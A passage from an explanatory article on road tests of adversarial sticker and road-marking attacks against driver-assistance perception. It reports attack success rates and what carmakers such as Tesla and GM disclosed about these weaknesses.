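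Three of the four cars in the road tests wouldn't have needed correction against these particular stickers, which lowers p, the share of driving in which a correction can bring any gain. The same printed sticker worked every time on the fourth car, so it would probably work on other cars of that model. The tests covered only transfer attacks that hide signs. In Wang and colleagues' calculations for public models, a transferred attack that creates a false stop sign succeeded in 64.2% of approaches, compared with 12.4% for a hiding attack from the same earlier paper.

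### What carmakers have disclosed

Sato and colleagues checked manuals and support pages for production lane-centring systems, including those from Tesla and GM. None listed roads with dirty patches among conditions the system can't handle. A detailed map could have exposed the false lane lines, but at the time Tesla rejected such maps for Autopilot as a "non-scalable approach".

Wang and colleagues reported the two successful attacks to the manufacturer of the affected car. Their agreement with the companies keeps the exact models anonymous, so owners can't tell from the study whether their car is the vulnerable model.
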